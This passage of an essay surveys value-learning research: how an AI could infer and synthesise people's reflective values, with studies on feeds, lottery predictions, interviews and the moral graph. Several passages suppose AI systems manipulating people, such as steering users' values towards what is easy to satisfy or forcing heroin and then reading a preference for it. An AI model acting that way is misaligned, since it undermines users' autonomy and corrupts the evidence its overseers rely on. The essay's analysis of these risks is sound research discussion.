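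The average may also be a view the person will never hold. Suppose a new argument is equally likely to leave the ethicist with a concern for animals of 100 or of 0. The system would use 50. Armstrong notes this problem and adds that a system might then have an incentive to manipulate people so that their later values match its estimate.

Correcting a factual error doesn't always lead to a single answer either. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes someone who thinks that eating pigs is fine because they have no souls, and that liposuction is wrong because it defiles a body that has one. If this person stopped believing in souls, they might give up pork because pigs can suffer, and accept liposuction because they no longer think it defiles anything. Or they might keep both opinions and defend them instead as natural and traditional. Armstrong wants the system to predict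 how the person would respond, a psychological question that the facts about souls can't settle.

A later example, *Synthesising divergent preferences*, applies the method to someone who has never thought hard about population ethics. This person vaguely favours maximising total happiness, likes equality, and remembers many good and bad societies from history and fiction. The system predicts how the person would react to two arguments. The mere addition argument is, roughly, that adding people whose lives are worth living makes nothing worse, and that sharing welfare more equally afterwards is an improvement. The person would accept this logic, so the system gives total happiness more weight. But they would recoil from the repugnant conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. The final utility function keeps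 all three concerns and mostly rules out worlds that maximise one by largely sacrificing the others.

Armstrong chose those arguments because philosophers know them well, and he admits that his choice and their order could affect the result. He also counts the mere addition argument in favour of total happiness because it sounds persuasive, even to people whose other preferences should lead them to reject it. Persuasiveness is a questionable standard for reflection, since many bad arguments sound persuasive.

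Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, objected to how the example puts different utilities on one scale. Armstrong divides each utility by the difference between the best and the worst that the person could achieve for it. Dai pointed out that two people with identical values would then get different syntheses if one were more capable. For example, a billionaire can affect many more lives than a nurse, so each additional happy life would count for less in the billionaire's synthesis. Armstrong replied that the scale is supposed to measure how much depends on the person's choice. Dai would prefer to keep options open while philosophers make progress, whereas Armstrong said he was "entirely convinced" that people have no true values to discover.

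That disagreement affects how to classify the ethicist's verdict. Armstrong deliberately calls the priority of morality a meta-preference, not a belief. Watson would say that the ethicist has judged meat-eating to be wrong and could be mistaken about that, much as she could be mistaken about what cattle feel. If Watson is right, Armstrong's synthesis will reflect how firmly the ethicist holds the judgement but not whether it is correct. Likewise, the synthesis for someone with cruel values and no wish to change them would be cruel.

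### Can one person's preferences supply the rules for everyone?

A commenter on *“Moral” as a preference label* objected that many moral principles are about how different people's preferences should fit together. Freedom of speech, for example, is a principle for living with each other's opinions, and doesn't favour any of them. The commenter argued that a system can't learn such principles by observing one person or derive them from logic. The designers would therefore have to supply a principle like Kant's, to act only on rules that one could want everybody to follow, as another normative assumption.

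One person's preferences can include impartial moral principles, so the objection goes too far if it denies this. Harsanyi's landlord has a ranking of tax systems that gives every tenant equal weight, and an observer could learn it by asking. Armstrong could treat it as one of the landlord's meta-preferences. But if a tenant thinks that promises matter more than average welfare, the two disagree about how to resolve their differences, and neither person's synthesis can determine whose principle should apply to both. Armstrong set this problem aside and, in the earlier post, called it the easier case. It would be easier if people mostly agreed about fairness and differed only in what they wanted for themselves.

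### Learning how people want to deliberate

A second approach would have the system learn the method of moral reflection and leave its conclusions open. It came up in a 2016 forum discussion of Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, which concerns cooperative IRL, in which a system and a person pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. Armstrong (2016) argued that such a system would have to do "moral philosophy exactly as a human would, and to do it well". Dai asked whether the researchers who had proposed cooperative IRL understood this difficulty.

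Paul Christiano described what he understood to be the view of Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). On this view, humans have preferences about how to deliberate about moral questions, and an IRL system should learn to deliberate in a way they endorse and then do so, instead of trying to learn their views on subjects like population ethics directly. Christiano found this view very reasonable, but warned that he had discussed the question with Russell only once and might have misunderstood him.

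Learning how a person prefers to deliberate has a clear advantage over Armstrong's weights. The ethicist may not know what she thinks about lab-grown beef, but she probably knows how she would like to find out. She would read the best arguments on both sides, check how producers make it, and talk to a colleague who disagrees with her. A system that followed this procedure could reach a verdict she had never considered. The approach works less well for someone who prefers to hear only arguments that let them keep eating meat. That is also a preference about deliberation, and a system that learned it faithfully would not help correct the person's mistakes.

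Endorsement is also weak evidence if the system can influence it. Armstrong worried about an AI that forces heroin on someone and infers from their request for more that they wanted it all along. The commenter jessicata replied that a sensible learner wouldn't plan to do this. If the learner assigns a 40% probability to the person liking heroin, with a value of 5 to them, and a 60% probability to their disliking it, with a value of −5, the expected value of giving it to them is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. If the person's answers are 80% reliable whether or not they are given the drug, forcing it on them also provides no extra information, so the system leaves them alone. Armstrong answered that a system that always assumes the person is perfectly rational could still infer a preference for heroin that applies only after someone has forced it on them. The same system could choose whichever style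 of deliberation produced the answers that were easiest to satisfy, then record the person's approval.

An anonymous contributor who had worked on IRL thought Dai expected too much of it. The contributor wrote that IRL algorithms aim to learn shorter-term, instrumental preferences, not the whole of human value. They had the impression that few people see moral philosophy as a separate type of activity that would benefit less from AI than others. AI assistants would help with essentially every task, including working out the consequences of important decisions and deciding when to keep options open. The contributor added that nobody understood this gradual process very well.

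This worried Dai, who expected AI to help first with the activities that people understand best in mathematical terms, such as scientific computing, proofs and chess. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last, because it is hard to say what people are doing when they try to work out their values, or how anyone would recognise a correct answer. Powerful systems might then be serving people who don't know what they value, or who are sure they know and are wrong. Christiano tentatively thought that Dai overestimated how uneven AI's help would be, and that philosophical errors would do only modest harm over the next century or so of progress. He wanted to treat the problem separately from keeping AI under control.

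AI's progress in mathematics in 2025 and 2026 fits the first half of Dai's forecast, since a computer can check a proof line by line. There is much less evidence on the second half. The February 2026 papers that give each value its own reward left reflection out, which suggests that researchers still find it hard to formalise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that even strong language models struggled to match human judgements on nuanced moral questions, but the studies it cited are from 2022 and 2023, too old to be good evidence about current models. Matching people's judgements is also an odd test of skill at moral philosophy, because a system that was better at it than people would presumably disagree with them sometimes. There is no obvious better test, which itself gives Dai's forecast some support.

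### What a wiser version of a person would want

Ideal-adviser theories ask what a person would want if they were better informed, to avoid relying on that person's present habits of thought. Yudkowsky (2004) extended the idea from one person to humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

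Knowing more would correct the ethicist's factual errors, and thinking faster would let her work through arguments she has no time for now. Being more the person she wishes she were would make her second-order desires count, so her wish to be free of her taste for beef would affect the result even if it never showed in what she ate. Armstrong says that his own method could include the first steps of such a process, by counting futures in which people change themselves in ways they want. He is wary of going much further, because a neater and more philosophical result is more likely to lose something that people care about.

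A more basic objection is that different ways of idealising the same person may lead to different values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes one way this could happen. When someone resolves a moral dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken, so the order in which the person considers dilemmas can affect their conclusions.

Suppose the ethicist's concern for animals has a strength of 5, her attachment to family traditions 6 and her liking for convenience 4, and that whichever is outweighed in a dilemma loses half its strength. If she first thinks about a quick weekday burger, her concern for animals outweighs convenience by 5 to 4, and she gives the burger up. She then thinks about her family's holiday roast, where tradition outweighs her concern for animals by 6 to 5. If she starts with the roast instead, tradition still prevails, but her concern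 for animals falls to 2.5 before she considers the burger. Convenience then outweighs it, and she keeps eating the burger. Whether she gives up the burger therefore depends on which dilemma she considers first, even though she starts with the same intuitions.

People's views may still converge if they reflect for long enough. The survey of professors offers little support for this, since even people who reflect on ethics for a living were divided about eating meat. But this is weak evidence, because a human career is nothing like the idealised process. A more modest version of the proposal could act only where most reasonable idealisations agree. Few idealisations of the ethicist seem likely to want cattle to suffer for no reason. They may disagree about whether she should eat the holiday roast, in which case the modest version would give no guidance.

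### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala thought that value learning had started without a proper account of what values are. He listed requirements for one, and *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* gives a revised list of eight. An account should be psychologically realistic, allow for differences between individuals, make testable predictions and fit with existing theories. It should cover every kind of value, as well as inner conflict and desires about desires. It should also explain how values change and how people extend them to new situations.

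The last requirement is the hardest for a model that only records preferences. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, a flight across the country could in theory have exposed its operator to countless trespass lawsuits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it took away little that landowners cared about. A model that had learned only that people prefer unlimited ownership of the sky couldn't have worked this out. By the same test, *Desiderata for a model of human values* finds no obvious way for the single-reward proposal to extend values to new cases or to let them change.

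Sotala proposes that values are mental concepts that people have come to associate with reward, and that now carry a positive or negative feeling themselves. The feeling depends on context. Rats, for example, normally dislike very salty water but start to want and like it when their bodies lack salt. Moral values fit this account because many moral judgements begin as a quick feeling of approval or disgust. Sotala follows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people mostly reason afterwards, to justify what they already feel. On this view, when two intuitions are evenly matched, people think about the problem "until one side feels right" and then stop.

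Reflection is then a contest between feelings, which a value learner could simulate. The learner could also consider more of a person's intuitions at once than the person can, and point out cases they had overlooked. Sotala also suggests that, where several outcomes are possible, the system might nudge people towards the values that would be easiest to satisfy, as long as their current values approve of this. That condition protects people who dislike being steered, but it protects less well those who have never thought about the matter and would agree to almost anything that sounded helpful.

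He acknowledges that the account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't explain why the addict gives in to the craving. It also has trouble with feelings that people disown, since it would count both guilt about working on Sundays and Sam's fear of the café where he was robbed as values. The account needs a criterion other than strength of feeling to distinguish the ethicist's objection to burgers from Sam's fear.

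### Inferring values from other values

One difference is that the ethicist has reasons for her objection. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such reasons let an observer predict values that a person has never shown. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because almost everyone values their health. Similarly, someone who knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and that she believes vaccines prevent it, can infer that she values being vaccinated.

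Standard IRL would more naturally infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and the sum covers the other outcomes xᵢ that it affects. The impact on an outcome x is the difference o makes to the expected value of x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)·P(x | o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)·P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)·P(¬x | ¬o)]

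The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 15% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to her. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. De Font-Reaulx adds that the full formula should treat o as something that someone brings about. Otherwise, if people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated, the vaccine could appear to cause flu.

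The formula can explain how the ethicist reacts to a new menu. Suppose the taste of a burger is worth 2, animal suffering is worth −5, and she thinks ordering a burger increases the probability of such suffering by 0.23. The impact is −1.15, so the burger is worth 0.85 to her, the same as before. For a burger made from lab-grown beef, the increase in probability is zero, so the observer can predict a value of 2 without having seen her order one. But the observer needs to know her reasons, and can't learn them from her ten dinners.

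Some reflection follows this calculation. When people learn that an action has effects they hadn't known about, its value changes, as do the values of actions that lead to it. But the formula takes intrinsic values as given, so it can't represent the ethicist asking whether her pleasure should count at all against an animal's pain, or wishing that it counted for less. It also doesn't easily cover duties that don't depend on consequences, such as keeping a promise that nobody would miss.

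De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. Suppose someone values smoking only because they think it barely affects their health. A system could help them get what they want now, or what they would want if they knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx stipulates that this smoker would not smoke if they knew the truth, but there were three possible answers to what the person who believed in souls would want. A system that acts on corrected beliefs therefore needs a theory of how the person would revise their values, as well as the correct facts.

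### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any set of preferences, however well informed, can be the target for a system that assists someone for years. In their model of choice, a person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health or kindness, then tries to weigh those evaluations against each other, and finally decides. The weighing can fail. For example, someone choosing between a poor democracy and a rich dictatorship may find neither better overall, without regarding them as equally good. A weighted sum such as Armstrong's can't represent this case, because it always produces a ranking or an exact tie.

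Under some value-learning proposals, a system could often serve people's informed preferences by modelling what they would want if they knew more or thought harder. It could also give more weight to decisions that people have deliberated over for longer. This would favour an ethicist's moral verdict over her choice of dinner, but it would also favour a long-planned tax fraud over a sudden urge to be honest.

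Informed preferences also don't settle what a system should do when people change without becoming better or worse informed. Someone may drift away from old commitments, adopt a new way of life, or adapt to oppressive conditions. A system that served whatever the person wanted at the moment would have a reason to change those wants. Averaging over the person's past, present and future selves would require deciding how much each should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider ideal observers and extrapolated volition, but find it far from clear how to apply such abstract principles.

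Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should meet the standards of its role. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should be uncertain about what a person values, and should not assume that a preference in one context applies in another. It should help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It should understand that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It should also refuse to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings, since raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it.

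This moves moral reflection to two places. The user still reflects on their own life, and the assistant leaves room for that. Other people reflect on what good assistance is, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide together. Such an assistant wouldn't need to discover the ethicist's single correct ranking of burgers and lentils before helping her. It could remember that she thinks eating meat is wrong, ask whether she would like vegetarian suggestions, and not raise the subject at every meal.

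The standards can still conflict when she asks for a burger. Respect for her autonomy favours ordering it, while respect for her deeper values favours at least reminding her of them. A good friend might give the reminder, but a good waiter probably wouldn't. The proposal also depends on telling acceptable changes in values from unacceptable ones. If the ethicist slowly stops caring about cattle because the assistant makes burgers so easy to order, someone has to judge whether the change is her own or the assistant's doing.

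## What does asking people to reflect add to behavioural data?

An assistant could learn the ethicist's verdict on meat by asking her, while an observer who watched her dinners for years might still be unsure of it. But people sometimes give answers that make them look good or that the question suggested, and they may answer differently a month later. Researchers have compared what people say with what they do on social media and in choices between gambles. They have also designed interviews intended to make people think before they answer.

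### Engagement and stated preferences

In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm chose which tweets to show users mainly by predicting how they would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users wanted to see the tweets it chose. For each of 806 American users, the study collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

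Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets. When asked, though, the participants rated its picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political picks were also much angrier. By the participants' own account, an observer who inferred what people want from time spent would have been wrong about politics.

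Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each reader's roughly twenty tweets by that reader's answers, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and made a new feed from the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed, and about as much towards the other side.

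That pattern is some evidence that the participants weren't just trying to look good, since people who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents. It also suggests that many people want political loyalty on reflection, and that it isn't only an impulse the algorithm exploits. But the study didn't ask for much reflection. Participants answered questions about some twenty tweets in a row, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out fatigue, although they excluded people who failed attention checks. Showing the tweets in random order kept fatigue from favouring either feed.

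Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and did not show readers more of their own side. This is a promising remedy, but the improvement came from a standard the researchers added, not from what participants had said they wanted.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feed on X (formerly Twitter) with people's broader values. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They then calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's order of values matches the order in the posts and −1 if it is exactly reversed.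 The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm boosted.

People may exaggerate how much they care about caring. But values stated purely for show would be unlikely to match the accounts people follow, so the answers probably contain real information. The participants' other behaviour matched their stated values to very different degrees:

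| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may be shown more similar posts. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it as a cause, and the evidence on replies is limited. Only 149 participants supplied the 961 likes, reposts and replies in the analysis, and replies were 6.8% of all engagement.

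In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of alignment research, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that "engagement is not necessarily endorsement". The table supports this warning for replies, but much less for reposts, which are also behaviour. An observer could learn a good deal about people's values from their deliberate actions, but the researchers had to ask people what they valued to find out which actions those were.

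### Past choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people give an AI system both choices and statements, which it might then use to choose for them. The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with real money at stake. They then wrote instructions describing their preferences, while able to see their earlier choices. Finally, they chose from 13 similar pairs. They didn't know these last choices would be the test, so they had no reason to make their choices agree with what they had written.

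One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted the person's later choices. Ellis and Huang also tested the AI with no information about the person, and with instructions that Claude had written from the first 13 choices.

| Information about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
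| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote | 73% |
| The first 13 choices | 74% |

The AI scored 74% with the choices and 71% with the instructions, compared with 65% when it knew nothing about the person. The three-point gap between the choices and the instructions is less than half a choice in 13, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With just two of the more difficult early choices, the AI predicted about as well as it did with the instructions.

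Ellis and Huang conclude that people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546 and used terms such as "expected" and "value" far more often. Claude's instructions predicted about as well as the choices did, which shows that a text can hold most of the information. But Claude based its instructions on the choices, so they summarise behaviour and don't show that the participants held considered views that a better writer could have expressed. When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it got 71% right, no better than with the participants' own instructions, so the benefit of having a model write them also depends on the model.

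Choices predicted better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Much of this variation between people was related to a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both probabilities are divided by four, the options become a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and under standard theory the person should still prefer the $30. Many people switch. Among participants who never switched, instructions predicted about as well as choices. Each additional switch, up to four, lowered the accuracy of instructions by 4.1 points and that of choices by 2.6. Preferences like these may simply be harder to describe.

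Participants were also poor judges of which of the two AIs suited them. When they were asked to choose one to act for them, only 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

Accuracy here means agreement with later choices, so the test can't show which source is closer to what people endorse. Suppose the ethicist goes on eating burgers at seven dinners in ten and lentils at the other three. An AI that had seen her past dinners would predict a burger every time and be right 70% of the time. A second AI that knew only that she thinks eating meat is wrong might predict lentils every time and be right 30% of the time. She might still want the second AI to order her dinners, even though the first predicts them better.

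Lotteries rarely produce this sort of conflict, so they are a good test of how well people can describe their preferences but show little about whether people endorse those preferences. Still, someone who saw that their two lottery choices were inconsistent might want to revise one, and the experiment would count the revision as an error. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear where statements and choices diverge, for example because people want to look good or are impatient.

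An assistant given both a person's instructions and their past choices still has to decide which to follow when they conflict. For Claude, the two sources led to different predictions in a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicting cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this difference. Whatever the reason, the choice of model partly determined whether a person's words or their past choices carried more weight, and the participants had no say in this.

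### Dialogues that build a personal reward model

If people write poor instructions, an interviewer might help them do better. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that interviews a person about a value and then judges new situations on their behalf. In their first study, 21 students defined respectful behaviour for an agent that gathers apples on a small grid where each of four agents owns an orchard.

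The system first shows the student a varied set of scenes, and the student explains whether the agent is being respectful in each. A language model guesses which features the student is relying on and suggests others to consider, and the student can then revise their answers. Next, the system looks for the scene it is least sure about, using

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability that the language model gives to that label. A scene with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. Afterwards, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new scenes. It serves as a reward function made of words.

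Blair and colleagues compared the full system with a version that used the students' explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, the full system agreed with the students' own labels 68% of the time, and the simpler version 59%. In a second study, nine students decided what a driverless car should do in Moral Machine dilemmas, and the scores were 65% and 53%. The second difference is only just statistically significant, and both studies used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

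The dialogue was most useful when people disagreed about what a value meant. Students in the first group used 12 features between them to judge respect. Some used seven, while one considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. An ordinary neural network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, and networks trained on 30 labels from a single student reached 59% accuracy. In the driving study, where people agreed more, collecting more plain judgements was quicker and worked better than the dialogue. Networks trained on 30 labels from one student reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the dialogue. Thirty labels took about seven minutes at the students' average speed, while the dialogue took more than 18.

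The system's suggestions also changed the answers. In interviews afterwards, several students in the first study said that the features it proposed had made them reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues count this as successful reflection, and it may be. But if the system asks whether collecting rubbish before apples shows respect, a student may realise that the order matters, or may just accept the idea because the system makes it sound reasonable.

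This affects the accuracy figures too, because the students labelled the test scenes after the dialogue. The system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced how they labelled the scenes. The simpler version also had less text, so some of the gain could come from extra information rather than reflection. Collecting labels before the dialogue and again a few weeks after it would show how much the conversation changed the students' answers and whether the change lasted. The month that Bašić and Verrina left between norm ratings and games served a similar purpose.

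### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, to collect values and decide which should guide an AI. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

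The interviewer, GPT-4, tried to get past slogans. If a participant answered with a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of things that the person attends to when choosing and regards as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet would go on a card, because being open is just a means to having dinner. The idea comes partly from Charles Taylor, who gave the example of a soldier judging some of his own desires to be cowardly. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

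In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which each value was judged wiser than the next.

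To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value gains standing when people judge it wiser than another, and gains more if the other value has high standing. Suppose ten people judge value A wiser than value B, and three others judge value D wiser than A. A count of votes puts A first, but PageRank puts D first, because A's support also counts towards D. The researchers hope this will bring expertise to the top. In the one case they report, the value most often stated by women who had considered an abortion climbed in the PageRank order as more votes came in, while it slipped slightly in a simple count. But the method can also let the judgments of three people outweigh those of ten, which is an advantage only if the three understand something the others have missed.

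Participants liked the process. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's own account of the trial, reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. People who had opened with ideological statements were no less likely to feel that their cards expressed what they cared about.

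These figures are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. Most people would be pleased with a thoughtful description of their values, even if it was rather flattering. The interviewer's questions about past choices are meant to guard against this, since a history is harder to invent than a slogan, but nobody checked the histories. The participants also said what a chatbot should consider when advising a stranger, so they didn't have to resist any temptation themselves. The ethicist could produce an excellent card about animals and still eat meat.

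The stories are a more serious source of suggestion, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and propose using real changes of mind from users' conversations instead. A simple test would be to show other participants an equally well-written story about someone making the opposite change. If they also said this person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than anyone's values.

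The study did not train a model on the graph. Klingefjord reports in *Wise AI* having raised a small grant to fine-tune an open model as the next step. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers and many others, places this work among "thick" models of value, which represent why people care about something as well as how they rank it. It describes such models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also gives a reason to doubt that any interviewer can be neutral. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, and choosing those questions already requires a view of what integrity is.

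### Judgement by a later self

Even a good interview records what a person thinks on one occasion. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told the equivalent number who die. The order of survey questions can also affect the answers. Kanwal and Tran therefore define reflective endorsement as a judgement that a person makes later, about a whole course of events.

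In their notation, τ is everything that happens between the start and a final time T, including what the AI does and how the person's beliefs and preferences change. The person's preferences at time t are θₜ, so their final preferences are θ_T. An AI's behaviour is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with the whole history, judged by their final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. D is high if the person would prefer some readily available change to what happened. If the ethicist looks back on a year of meals and wishes that her assistant had suggested lentils more often, D is high, however much she enjoyed each burger.

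This definition can record regret, which a ranking of the ethicist's dinners can't, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to whoever applies it. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure D or which parts of the history are open to revision. The result also depends on T. The ethicist may be content after dinner, ashamed the next morning and amused by her scruples ten years later. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, but someone would still have to choose the period.

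The final preferences are also no more unified than the earlier ones. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, but don't say how to combine these layers when the person looks back. If the ethicist still loves burgers at time T and still thinks eating them is wrong, the later self who is supposed to judge her conflict still has it. A separate constraint in their framework limits conflict between layers but, like the structural account of purified preferences, doesn't determine which layer should take priority.

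A more worrying problem is that the AI helps to produce the later self. If an assistant wore away the ethicist's concern for cattle, she might end up approving of everything it had done. Kanwal and Tran's remedy is to limit the AI's influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(t) = distance between expected θₜ with the AI and expected θₜ under the baseline

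The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a limit δ.

Suppose that the ethicist's concern for animals would stay at 8 out of 10 without an assistant. One assistant wears it down by 0.1 a week, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 1 over ten weeks and adds up to 5.5. Another gives her a sound argument in the first week that lowers her concern to 7.4, where it stays. That gap is 0.6 every week and adds up to 6. A budget of 5.8 would allow the slow erosion but forbid the argument, because the sum counts a lasting change again each week. The limit δ could stop the erosion, but only once the gap had grown large enough. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, though as written it limits the size of the gap.

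A different baseline could reverse this result. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a good friend would have given the ethicist the same argument, the second assistant has caused no gap. Choosing the baseline therefore settles much of the question of which influences are legitimate. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may not protect the person's agency.

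Another of their constraints forbids the AI from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would rule out an assistant that misled the ethicist about how farms treat cattle, but not one that told her only true things while making sure she rarely thought about farms.

A stricter rule, from earlier work that Kanwal and Tran discuss, would require an AI's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice it may often be the only option that does.

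Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a sketch and report no tests of them. Researchers can measure some kinds of influence, though. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than people who kept it. The difference between the groups estimates how much Facebook had affected its users. Researchers would have to ask the members of each group whether they endorsed their attitudes, and their answers would depend on the attitudes they had ended up with.
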